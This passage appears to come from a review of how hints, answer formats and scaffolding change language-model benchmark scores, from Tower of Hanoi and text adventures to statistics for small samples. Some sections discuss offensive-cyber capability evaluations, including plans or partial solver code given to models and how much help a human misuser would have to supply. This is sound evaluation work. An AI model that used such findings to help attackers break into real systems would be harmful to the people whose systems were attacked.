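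The error rate also rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues varied the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and found that models made more mistakes later when the record contained more. Reasoning models did not have this problem. They could also carry out far more steps in a single answer, over 2,100 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These steps differ from Hanoi moves, so the figures don't show how many disks either model could manage.

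A constant error rate does not fully explain the Hanoi results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether this randomness caused the failures. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token, its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine.

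Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a kind of error that doesn't depend on random choice. They suggest that attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out relevant earlier tokens, is always slightly imprecise. The imprecision builds up over a long text and produces a wrong token when it crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, the amount of noise per token (r) and roughly how many kinds of error are plausible (q). When q is 2, it simplifies to:

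accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

In the formula, c is the length of the task. Accuracy stays high for short tasks, then drops quickly as they get longer. If accuracy is 50% at 100 moves, the formula gives 94% at 50 moves and 16% at 200, while a constant error rate per move would give 71% and 25%.

To test this, Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. The prompt also gave a rule for which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the binary move number. Move 12, for example, is 1100, so it moves the third disk. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased, and the formula fitted the decline well. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the cause is accumulated small errors, not a failure of reasoning. The good fit supports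 this but does not prove it, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth declines.

Errors in carrying out a method can also differ from puzzle to puzzle. *LEAD* (2026) reports that o4-mini's mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi were mostly wrong choices of move. In the checkers puzzle, it mostly chose legal moves but recorded the resulting board incorrectly, especially when the board had long rows of the same colour.

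If a model fails on a long list when the prompt supplies the method, that counts as a capability failure. But the same model can do a shorter version of the task, so any claim about this ability has to state the list length.

### One move at a time

If long answers or keeping track of the disks caused the failures, asking for fewer moves at a time should help. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time, using a program that showed them the position after each move and blocked illegal moves. Both models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues suggest that a single long answer lets a model recite a memorised solution. But they ran each test only once and didn't try the reasoning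 versions of the models with this program.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks, mostly because they kept making legal moves that shifted disks back and forth.

The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) was much more successful, solving a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. For each move, a new request gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move.

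| Study | Method in the prompt | Moves per answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | With and without | All | Collapse from seven or eight disks in both versions |
| Su and colleagues | None described | One | Earlier collapse than with a single answer |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | None described | A few | Failure from about eight disks |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Yes | One | 20 disks solved, with voting |

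The system also used voting, in which it requested several answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other. If an answer is right with probability p and has only one wrong competitor, the right answer wins the vote with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)³)

If p is 99.9%, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole million-move puzzle has about a 99.9% chance of success. Without voting, the chance of getting every move right would be practically zero.

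Voting doesn't explain all of the improvement. With 99.9% accuracy per move, a model without voting would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles and 36% of ten-disk puzzles. Combining the method with small steps may have mattered more, since neither helped in the other studies. Similarly, GPT-4 explored reliably in the slot-machine problem only when its prompt included several additions at once. But the Hanoi studies used different models and prompts, so confirming the effect of the combination would require one experiment that varies both the method and the number of moves per answer.

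Meyerson and colleagues show that GPT-4.1 mini can reliably choose the next move when given the strategy, but not that it could carry out a million moves by itself, because the harness kept the process in order and the voting removed the mistakes. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the number of disks at which they failed is weak evidence about current models.

### When the answer format helps or gets in the way

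The menu in the persuasion game led o1-preview to use an ability it hadn't used unprompted. A format can also prevent a model from showing an ability, as when the move list exceeded the model's output limit.

Less extreme formats can have the same effect. One example is JSON, a standard layout of named fields that programs can read easily. If the answer field comes before the explanation field, a model that isn't allowed to reason beforehand has to answer without any written working.

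Research on such formats has had mixed results. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which stricter formats lowered performance. Meyerson and colleagues cite other work in which forcing a model to write valid JSON, or follow another fixed grammar, often improved the system that used its output. Both can be true, because a strict format might make the model's reasoning slightly worse but still improve the whole system by ensuring that a program can read the answer. To measure only the harm to reasoning, researchers could let the model answer freely and have a separate program convert the answer.

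However, a badly formatted answer may also be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues first used a program that repaired formatting errors, then one that discarded any answer containing them. Discarding these answers reduced the number of moves for which the first two votes were both wrong. In their tests, models that got the format wrong had often become confused earlier in the answer. Researchers who repair such answers should therefore check how many of the repaired answers are correct before they blame the format for a low score.

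Writing the problem differently can also make it easier. Raju and Netrapalli had models multiply 7,869 by numbers of various lengths. In one version, they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels every digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with the ordinary one. Numbering the pieces in the checkers puzzle might help in the same way, as *LEAD* suggests, but the idea is untested there.

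### The same ban imposed in three ways

Candussio and colleagues tested whether it matters how researchers impose a restriction. They used the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using any of the forbidden words on the card. Two models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20B, played with 194 Italian cards under three kinds of restriction:

- **Instruction.** The prompt lists the forbidden words and tells the model to avoid them and any words with the same root.
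- **Blocking.** Software prevents the model from writing the words. One version bans parts of words in advance, while the other lets the model write and backs up whenever a forbidden word appears.
- **Internal steering.** The researchers find the internal feature most closely linked to each forbidden word and push the model's activity away from it. The prompt doesn't mention the forbidden words.

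| Descriptions that followed the rules | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20B without reasoning | gpt-oss-20B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | between 24.7% and 34.0% |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocking in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Blocking while writing | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Internal steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Reasoning helped gpt-oss-20B follow the instruction, but with reasoning, the model broke the rules more often under blocking than under the instruction. Blocking removed the forbidden words but left the model free to use the target word, which the prompt had not explicitly forbidden. Nearly all the remaining failures under blocking were descriptions that contained the target word.

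Candussio and colleagues also measured how easy the descriptions were to guess. A description passed if a second model, after reading it, had the start of the target word among its ten most likely next tokens. With Gemma as both describer and guesser, 11.3% of descriptions passed with the instruction, 17.0% with blocking while writing, and 21.1% with internal steering. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking leads to more precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes the model too cautious. With 194 cards, the difference between 11.3% and 17.0% could be chance, although more descriptions also passed with blocking (8.8%) than with the instruction (3.6%) when gpt-oss-20B was the guesser.

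The high score for internal steering is harder to interpret because almost half of the steered descriptions broke the rules, and forbidden words are usually the best clues. Candussio and colleagues think steering lets the model keep the ideas behind the forbidden words. Comparing only the descriptions that followed the rules would show whether steering produces better ones.

### A ready-made random choice

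Researchers can also supply part of a move rather than restrict the options. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, did this in a game based on an old Chinese story about a horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players choose an unused horse at the same time. The player with the faster horse earns a point, and each player gets half a point if they tie. The player with more points after seven rounds wins.

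A predictable player is easy to beat. For example, if one player always plays the fastest remaining horse, the other can lose the first round with horse 1, then play 7 against 6, 6 against 5 and so on, and win 6–1. Choosing at random from the remaining horses avoids this and breaks even on average against any opponent. If both players choose at random, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

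Language models are bad at producing random choices, so a model might identify randomising as the right strategy but be unable to do it. In every round, Yang therefore gave each model a randomly chosen horse, which it could use or ignore. As with the menu in the persuasion game, the model no longer had to produce the move, only to decide whether to use it.

Yang tested five models with three prompts. One described the rules neutrally, one told the story and encouraged clever strategies, and one said that random choice was the equilibrium. To measure randomisation, Yang calculated the ratio between how likely a model's choices would be if it tended to follow the random suggestions and how likely they would be if it ignored them. With seven horses left, choosing the suggested horse multiplies this ratio by 4.6, and choosing another multiplies it by 0.4.

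The stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the random horse more when the prompt said that random choice was the equilibrium. This fits a failure of initiative, since they could take the step when told. But the hint gave them the equilibrium, so the change doesn't show that they could have worked it out themselves. With the story prompt, o4-mini at first suspected that random play was best, then decided that the answer might be more complicated. The prompt's encouragement to be clever may have led it away from a correct idea.

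The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, remained predictable with every prompt. Doubao kept playing its fastest horses early, even when the prompt stated the equilibrium and a random horse was available. Neither a missing strategy nor trouble producing random numbers can explain this. It resembles the knowing-doing gap, although Doubao may have read that the strategy was the equilibrium without understanding why to use it.

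The strong models also stopped randomising against weak opponents, often rightly. Random play only breaks even, while a planned reply to a predictable opponent can win 6–1. Games between strong models are therefore a better test of whether a model randomises when it should. Even there, Yang's measure counts only use of the supplied horse, so it would miss a model that found its own way to vary its choices.

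## Tests that report scores with and without hints

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added help to find out why a model was failing. In some evaluations, researchers routinely run every task with and without help and report both scores. Game researchers want to know how far a model gets alone. AI developers who test for dangerous abilities also want to know how much help a person would have to add.

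### Text adventures with their original hint booklets

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a place and types a short command such as "get lamp". The game replies with what happens. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 25 of these games, which Infocom made in the 1980s. One game can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands.

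Each model played every game with and without the full text of InvisiClues, Infocom's official hint booklets. The booklets give a series of increasingly explicit hints for each puzzle. In *Zork I*, for example, the hints for a dam's control panel explain that the player can turn a bolt, that this takes a wrench, and that the panel has to be active first. A human player can stop at the vaguest hint that helps, but the models got all the hints at the start. The booklets don't include a walkthrough, which is a list of commands that wins the game.

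The version without clues also gave models some help, since in both versions they could return to any earlier point in the game. Being able to do so changed progress by more than 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

Phan and colleagues gave partial credit. They marked the checkpoints a player must pass to finish each game and measured a model's progress as the largest share of them it reached within 500 commands. They didn't use the games' own points, which often reward exploring more than advancing the story.

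| Model | Progress without clues | Progress with clues | Games finished with clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.3% | 13.4% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 |

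Without clues, no model finished a game, so GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout would have tied on a count of finished games. With clues, GPT-5 finished five games and got through an average of 62.5% of the checkpoints in the other 20.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini all made 22% or 23% progress without clues, but with clues Gemini finished far ahead of the other two. Gemini's main obstacle seems to have been solving the puzzles, while GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini had some further trouble that the clues didn't remove.

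### Why the clues were not enough

Allowing 800 commands instead of 500 raised GPT-5's progress only a little, from 37.8% to 41.2% without clues and from 70.0% to 74.7% with them.

The clues cover the puzzles, but not where the player is, what they are carrying or what they have already done. The models had to work that out from a history that could exceed 100,000 tokens, and they often got it wrong. Some treated an item as picked up when it wasn't. In *Zork I*, models misidentified the room where they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most models that climbed a cliff struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse the directions in their history. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a blog post about the same tests, adds that all the leading models had trouble with the maze in *Zork I*. As the history grew, models also tended to repeat old commands instead of making new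 plans.

A model needs the same kind of tracking to use a clue at the right time. The hints for the dam are in roughly the reverse order of the actions, since the player has to activate the panel and find the wrench before turning the bolt. A model that goes straight to the bolt is trying the right action too early. The booklet also covers the whole game, so most of it is irrelevant on any given turn.

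These are closer to capability failures than to failures of initiative, because the models had the puzzle solutions and instructions to finish the game but still couldn't keep track of where they were in it.

### Newer models and remembered solutions

Models have since become much better at text adventures without clues. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested models on 54 games written by people, including *Zork I*, and they have since added newer models. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.9% of available points within 500 commands, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned 57.0%. GPT-6 Astra's score is close to GPT-5's progress with clues in TextQuests, though the games and scoring differ too much for an exact comparison.

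Part of the improvement may come from memory. On GPT-6 Astra's first turn in *Zork I*, the summary of its reasoning included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". Players have documented these games thoroughly, so a model that remembers what they wrote has hints even when the prompt contains none. TextQuests uses equally famous games and has the same weakness.

Earlier models also began to play from remembered solutions, so memory isn't the whole explanation. According to Cui and colleagues, those models fell into unproductive loops after the first death or unexpected event, while GPT-6 Astra recovers and follows the solution to the end. Still, in 29 of the 54 games, none of GPT-6 Astra's five attempts reached the maximum score, although a walkthrough reaches it within 500 commands in 21 of those 29.

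Cui and colleagues also found that benchmarks that appear to test the same unaided ability often include different amounts of help in their prompts. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on simple cooking games, giving it the kinds of information that several benchmarks supply.

| Information in the prompt | Qwen3-8B's score |
|---|---|
| None of the extra information | 18% |
| The forms that commands can take, and rules of the game's world | 28% |
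| The forms that commands can take | 32% |
| A list of the commands that are valid at that moment | 39% |

Including the command syntax in the prompt nearly doubled the score, even though a player can get it by typing "help". Adding the rules of the game's world didn't raise the score further. Cui and colleagues don't object to such help but want researchers to report it, so that readers can compare the score with one from a minimal prompt.

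Even with a minimal prompt, a test can understate what a model can do. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to type its commands as plain text, it often kept writing after the first command, invented the game's replies and then treated them as real. On matching games, it scored 38.9% when it submitted each command through a tool and 5.3% when it typed them as text. The problem was the answer format, which a hint booklet would not have fixed.

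### Security exercises with guiding questions

Security researchers train and compete with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Cybench* (2024) turned 40 professional-level exercises from four competitions into a test for language models, and each exercise can be run in two ways.

In an unguided Cybench run, the model gets only the exercise and scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 otherwise. In a guided run, it also gets a series of questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains a certain weakness. The answer to the last question is always the flag, so researchers can compare success on that question directly with success in an unguided run. Guided runs also earn partial credit for the share of questions the model answers correctly.

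In one example, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last. It scored 0.8 for partial credit and 1 for the guided run. The question it got wrong asked it to find a file, and the next question named that file. The questions therefore serve as hints as well as checks, and they let GPT-4o continue from a point it had not reached alone. Its 0.8 doesn't mean that it would complete four-fifths of the exercise without guidance.

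Later users of the test don't always keep this detail. *Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 comparison of security agents, used the hard variant of 39 exercises, scored each only as a success or a failure, and averaged the results over three runs.

### A simulated network, a rough plan and partial code

Developers of leading models publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. For its *o3 and o4 mini system card* of April 2025, OpenAI built two simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. One resembled a small online shop, and the other was an easier exercise with two machines. The model had to plan and carry out a whole operation, from first access to reading protected data.

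OpenAI ran each exercise with three levels of help:

- **Normal.** The model got the goal and access to the first machine.
- **With hints.** It also got a rough plan.
- **With solver code.** It got part of a program that solves the exercise.

No model solved either exercise without help or with the plan. With the code, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly reliably. The older o1 and o3-mini solved only the easier one, and older models did not always read the code properly. OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini did not pose a high risk from autonomous operations, because neither could solve either exercise without the code.

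OpenAI also recorded which milestones each model reached. With the plan, o3 and o4-mini got much further through the online shop, up to a difficult step that they could pass only with the code. In the easier exercise, o4-mini reached every milestone without help but never solved the exercise, because it failed to carry out the final action. OpenAI left out some necessary milestones that its program couldn't detect reliably, and it describes the analysis as only a rough measure of progress.

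By the time of the GPT-5 card in August 2025, OpenAI had expanded the range to five exercises and dropped the runs with solver code because they had become too easy. Each model had 30 attempts at each exercise with the plan and 30 without it. The main GPT-5 reasoning model solved nothing without the plan and occasionally solved two of the easier exercises with it. The smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini solved only the two-machine exercise without the plan, and did so twice. With the plan, it solved that exercise consistently and two other easy ones a few times, and it was the first model to solve the online shop.

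OpenAI thinks the smaller model probably did better because it typically worked for longer before stopping. If so, the larger model's low score is partly due to stopping early, which a plan for the operation doesn't directly address. A third condition with an instruction to keep working might have been useful.

A model that scores zero on a task may still be able to do it occasionally. ChatGPT agent, a different model, failed all 16 of its earlier attempts at the two-machine exercise, then succeeded once in 30. A model with a 1-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 in a row 58% of the time.

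OpenAI also used different measures for the two conditions, so comparing their percentages requires care. Without the plan, its main measure was pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. With the plan, it reported pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Successes in 30 attempts | Pass@1 | Pass@12, by the usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3% | 40% |
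| 2 | 7% | 65% |

Because the number of attempts differs between conditions, a model that succeeded twice in each would score 65% without the plan and 7% with it, wrongly suggesting that the plan made it worse. To measure what the plan adds, researchers have to use the same number of attempts in both conditions.

### How much help a user would have to add

OpenAI judged that GPT-5-thinking-mini did not meet its bar for significant cyber risk, partly because the one exercise the model solved alone was simple and it needed "a nontrivial amount of aid" with the others.

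The same result is also a warning for risk assessment. A game benchmark can treat the score without clues as the main result because it measures what the model can do alone. But a person who wants to misuse a model can help it. If a model fails every time by itself but succeeds when given a plan, it could already be useful to anyone able to write that plan. A risk assessment based only on the score without help would miss this.

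The seriousness of the warning depends on who could supply the help. Because OpenAI had built the network, it could write a plan that identified the relevant parts and the rough order in which to deal with them. A skilled outsider would first have to discover much of that information, so success with the plan probably overstates how much the model would help such a person. The notes that helped Qwen in the ARC-AGI-3 games had a similar advantage, since the researchers already knew where its play had gone wrong. However, a real user can watch the model and correct it many times, while OpenAI's plan came only at the start. Testing the model with a hint from a skilled person who did not know the solution would give a better estimate of this risk.

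A model may also get help from another model rather than a person. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, describes a model that used another model's progress, which saved time and money. Two models that each fail alone might succeed together. RAND also recommends tests with active defenders, because success against a network that doesn't respond to attacks may overstate what a model could do against a real one.

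Pattern Labs, an outside firm, made a similar judgement about users when it tested GPT-5's main reasoning model for the same system card. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, eight of 14 medium ones and none of four hard ones. The firm concluded that the model would give limited assistance to a moderately skilled operator, which is a judgement about the person and the model together.

OpenAI's verdicts changed within a year. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) introduced OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, following the more specialised GPT-5.3 Codex. Later in 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. In hindsight, the successes with a plan in August 2025 were an early sign of what later models would do. But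 this is one sequence of models from one company, and the later verdicts don't show that the runs with a plan predicted later abilities better than other security tests did.

OpenAI has continued to report cyber range results, including in the system cards for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The GPT-5 card is still a clear example of comparing runs with and without a plan, though its figures are too old to describe current models.

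### How the gap opens and closes

A small gap between the two scores can mean that a model is too weak to use the help or that it already does well without it. Suppose a task has eight steps and a plan supplies four of them. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability p⁸ without the plan and p⁴ with it.

| Chance of getting a step right | Success alone | Success with the plan | Gap in points |
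|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 6% | 6 |
| 70% | 6% | 24% | 18 |
| 84% | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 95% | 66% | 81% | 15 |
| 99% | 92% | 96% | 4 |

As models improve, the gap grows at first because they can do more with the plan, then shrinks as they learn to solve the task without it. The table shows only the general pattern, since real steps differ in difficulty and hints rarely remove exactly half of them.

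TextQuests fits the first half of this pattern. The clues added 2.9 points to Llama 4 Scout's progress and 32.2 to GPT-5's. Gemini 2.5 Pro started lower than GPT-5, the strongest model, but gained more, at 37.4 points. In the cyber ranges, the runs with the most explicit help were the first to stop being informative. Runs with partial code distinguished o3 from older models in April 2025, but four months later OpenAI considered them too easy to report.

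Partial credit is most useful near the top of the table. A model with a 50% chance at each step would fail all 30 unaided attempts 89% of the time, but it would complete about one step per attempt on average. If that average rises from one model to the next, researchers can see an improvement before the first complete success. They should still report complete successes separately, because one hard step at the end can stop a model that has done everything else.

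When models start to succeed alone, evaluators need harder tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes two such tests. CyScenarioBench requires the model to carry out a whole operation rather than isolated tasks. FrontierCyber gives the model a goal on a real system but no directions about where to look or how to proceed. If a model fails some of these challenges alone, giving it a rough plan could again show which ones it can complete with some direction.

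## What a changed score does and does not show

A model's score may rise after a hint because the advice helped, but also because the hint gave away a fact, the layout of the prompt changed, or the model got lucky. An unchanged score is just as ambiguous. The table lists five common patterns of results, with the conclusion a reader might draw from each, a rival explanation, and a test that could help decide between them.

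| Result | Tempting conclusion | Rival explanation | Test that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help works | The model lacks the ability | The help addressed the wrong step, came too late, or left an obstacle such as an output limit in place | Test each step separately, with enough room to answer |
| The hint works | The model had the ability but didn't use it | The hint supplied missing knowledge, or any extra text would have helped | A vaguer hint, and an irrelevant hint of the same length |
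| Only the example works | The model learned the strategy from the example | It copied the order of the moves as a script | An example from another game, and a game in which the script fails |
| Only the menu works | The model could use the right move but hadn't thought of it | Fewer options made lucky choices more likely, or the menu's explanations helped | The same menu without the key move, and a player that picks from the menu at random |
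| Behaviour changes but success doesn't | The model can't benefit from the new behaviour | It took the step too late or badly, or the test was too small to detect a gain | Supply the result of the step from the start, and run more games |

GPT-4o and the Llama models fit the last row in the persuasion game. They scored low even in the REVEALED condition, which supplied the answers from the start, and this suggests that the tempting conclusion was right for them.

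Each of these tests also needs a comparison group that gets no help, because a model may succeed on a second attempt anyway, as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next often did in the video games.

### How help can mislead

A hint may supply knowledge that the model lacked. Suppose a model can't leave a locked room in a text adventure, then succeeds after reading that the key is under the rug. The model has shown only that it can pick up a key and open a door once told where the key is. The hint "Search the room before you try the door" would be a better test, because the model would still have to find the key.

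Shigemura's requests for miracles had the same weakness. One asked for solutions "such as supernatural intervention or unexplained coincidence", and the models' answers included divine intervention and unexplained coincidences. The models surely know about miracles, but a model that repeated the question would also have received credit.

A model can copy the order of moves in an example game without understanding it. If the example player asks two questions and then discloses two facts, a model that imitates this order will ask the right questions in every game of the same kind, whether or not it has worked out why they are useful. Researchers could test for imitation with a game in which following the same order wastes moves, such as one where the model can already see the answers.

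A menu makes lucky choices more likely. If a model knows the answers to 20% of questions and guesses among four options on the rest, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%, twice what it would score if it had to write the answers. The effect can be larger in a game with several turns. If two of the four moves on a menu are useful questions, a player that picks a move at random on each of eight turns will ask both questions in about 80% of games. An increase in questions after a menu is added is therefore weak evidence that the model saw a need for them. Wins are better evidence, as long as random play rarely wins.

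A variant may also change several things at once. The menu in the persuasion game both included a fuller explanation of the rules and bypassed the message classifier. Sometimes the important change is in the scoring. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small models on multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI games. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

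The fault was in their own scoring program, which gave credit only if the response or its last line began with the right letter, but the models had put their answers inside sentences. Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same responses with a program that looked for phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the average rose to 75.5%. When they instead had each model choose a letter after its existing reasoning, the average was 80.8%. Asking for reasoning had hardly changed the models' accuracy, although the original scores had made it look much lower.

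Researchers who try many prompts and report only the best one will usually overstate its effect. If they test ten useless hints on 20 games each, and the model always has a 20% chance of winning, it will win about seven games on average with the best hint, or 34%. There is also about a 28% chance that it will win eight or more games with at least one hint, which is at least double its true rate. Testing the best prompt again on new games removes this bias, as Karim and Keon's repeated test of their wording change showed.

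A model that fails a task even with help may still have the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a task always shows a lack of the ability it was designed to measure. Their examples include a dispute over puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as people on analogies like this. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a program to help them.

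A hint about analogies would not fix a counting problem, so failure after such a hint would not settle the dispute. A better test would let the model run code but still require it to work out the analogy itself. Help can also make a model do worse, as the demonstrations apparently did for Gemini Pro in the slot-machine problems.

### What 20 games can show

Researchers often run only a few games of each variant because every game costs money. Suppose a model wins 4 of 20 games (20%) in the default version and 12 of 20 (60%) with a hint. These percentages estimate the model's true win rates, meaning how often it would win over a very large number of games. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate 95% of the time.

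The usual formula, where p is the observed rate and n the number of games, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the usual confidence interval formula with fewer than a few hundred results. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title), by which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. In their simulations, 95% intervals from this formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. If a model fails every question, the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model could never succeed.

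Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 4 wins in 20, the interval is (0.200 + 0.096 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or 8% to 42%. For 12 wins in 20, it is (0.600 + 0.096 ± 0.235) / 1.192, or 39% to 78%.

| Wins | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
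| 4 of 20 | 2% to 38% | 8% to 42% |
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 81% | 39% to 78% |

The intervals for 4 and 12 wins don't quite overlap with the usual formula and overlap slightly with Wilson's, but neither result shows whether the hint helped. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against judging by overlapping error bars and recommends an interval for the difference itself. Here the difference is 40 points, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 62. If the hint did nothing, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. The hint probably helped, but 20 games are too few to tell whether it helped a little or a lot.

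Arawjo also recommends comparing versions on the same items, which removes differences in difficulty. The strength of the evidence then depends on how many outcomes changed in each direction, not only on the totals. If the model won the same four games with the hint as without it, plus eight others, all eight changed outcomes favour the hint, and chance would produce a result this one-sided less than 1% of the time. If it lost those four games and won 12 others, the changed outcomes split 12 to 4, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

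Detecting smaller effects takes many more games. To have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, researchers need about 80 games of each version, and for a rise from 20% to 30% they need about 290. Testing many variants also makes false positives more likely. Four variants tested on five models make 20 comparisons. If no variant had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 64% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance threshold.

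These calculations assume that the scores are correct, but in many experiments another language model does the scoring. Such judges tend to favour longer and more confident responses, so a hint that makes a model write more may raise its score without improving its play. Researchers often check a judge against a sample of human scores and trust it if the two mostly agree. Arawjo shows that this isn't enough. In his example, a real judge's agreement with people counted as "substantial", but its scores produced a convincing and entirely false result. He recommends using the human scores to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. His software reports no statistics if there are fewer than 15 results or, when it makes this correction, fewer than 15 human scores.

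### Four matched controls

A matched control differs from the helpful version only in the part that is supposed to help. Four such controls would rule out many of the explanations above, though nobody appears to have used all four in one study of language models.

In the persuasion game, the hint "find out what the other player wants before you argue" could be compared with an irrelevant hint of equal length, such as a sentence about the punctuation of the replies. If the win rate is 20% without a hint, 35% with the irrelevant hint and 60% with the real one, the advice accounts for only 25 points of the 40-point gain.

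The irrelevant hint should also go in the same place. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving an instruction can matter more than most hints do. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks, identifying the topic of a news item and judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Most of their prompts put the instruction next to the text and the request for an answer. Another version put the instruction and the list of possible answers before the text, and the request for an answer after it. This lowered accuracy for every model on both tasks, by 6 to 47 points. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% on the news items.

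The same change moved accuracy by at most about six points in either direction on two sets of longer reasoning questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may not recognise a single sentence as something to classify when the instruction is further away, but they didn't test this. These models are all small, so the result doesn't show that the leading models are equally sensitive. Still, a researcher who inserts a hint between an instruction and its text may be measuring the effect of the gap.

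A tester could show the model a well-played game of Twenty Questions before it plays the persuasion game. The rules and moves differ, but in both games a good player asks before acting. If this example helps as much as one from the persuasion game, the idea of asking first was probably enough. If it doesn't help, the model may have needed a strategy specific to the persuasion game, or may have been unable to apply the idea to a different game, like the students who knew the general's story and still could not solve the medical problem.

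One test would give the model the same form and explanations but leave questions, the key action, off the menu. The form would include a field for other moves, so the model could still ask. If the model writes a question in this field, it did not need the menu to suggest it. If it wins more games but still never asks, the form or the explanations must have helped in some other way.

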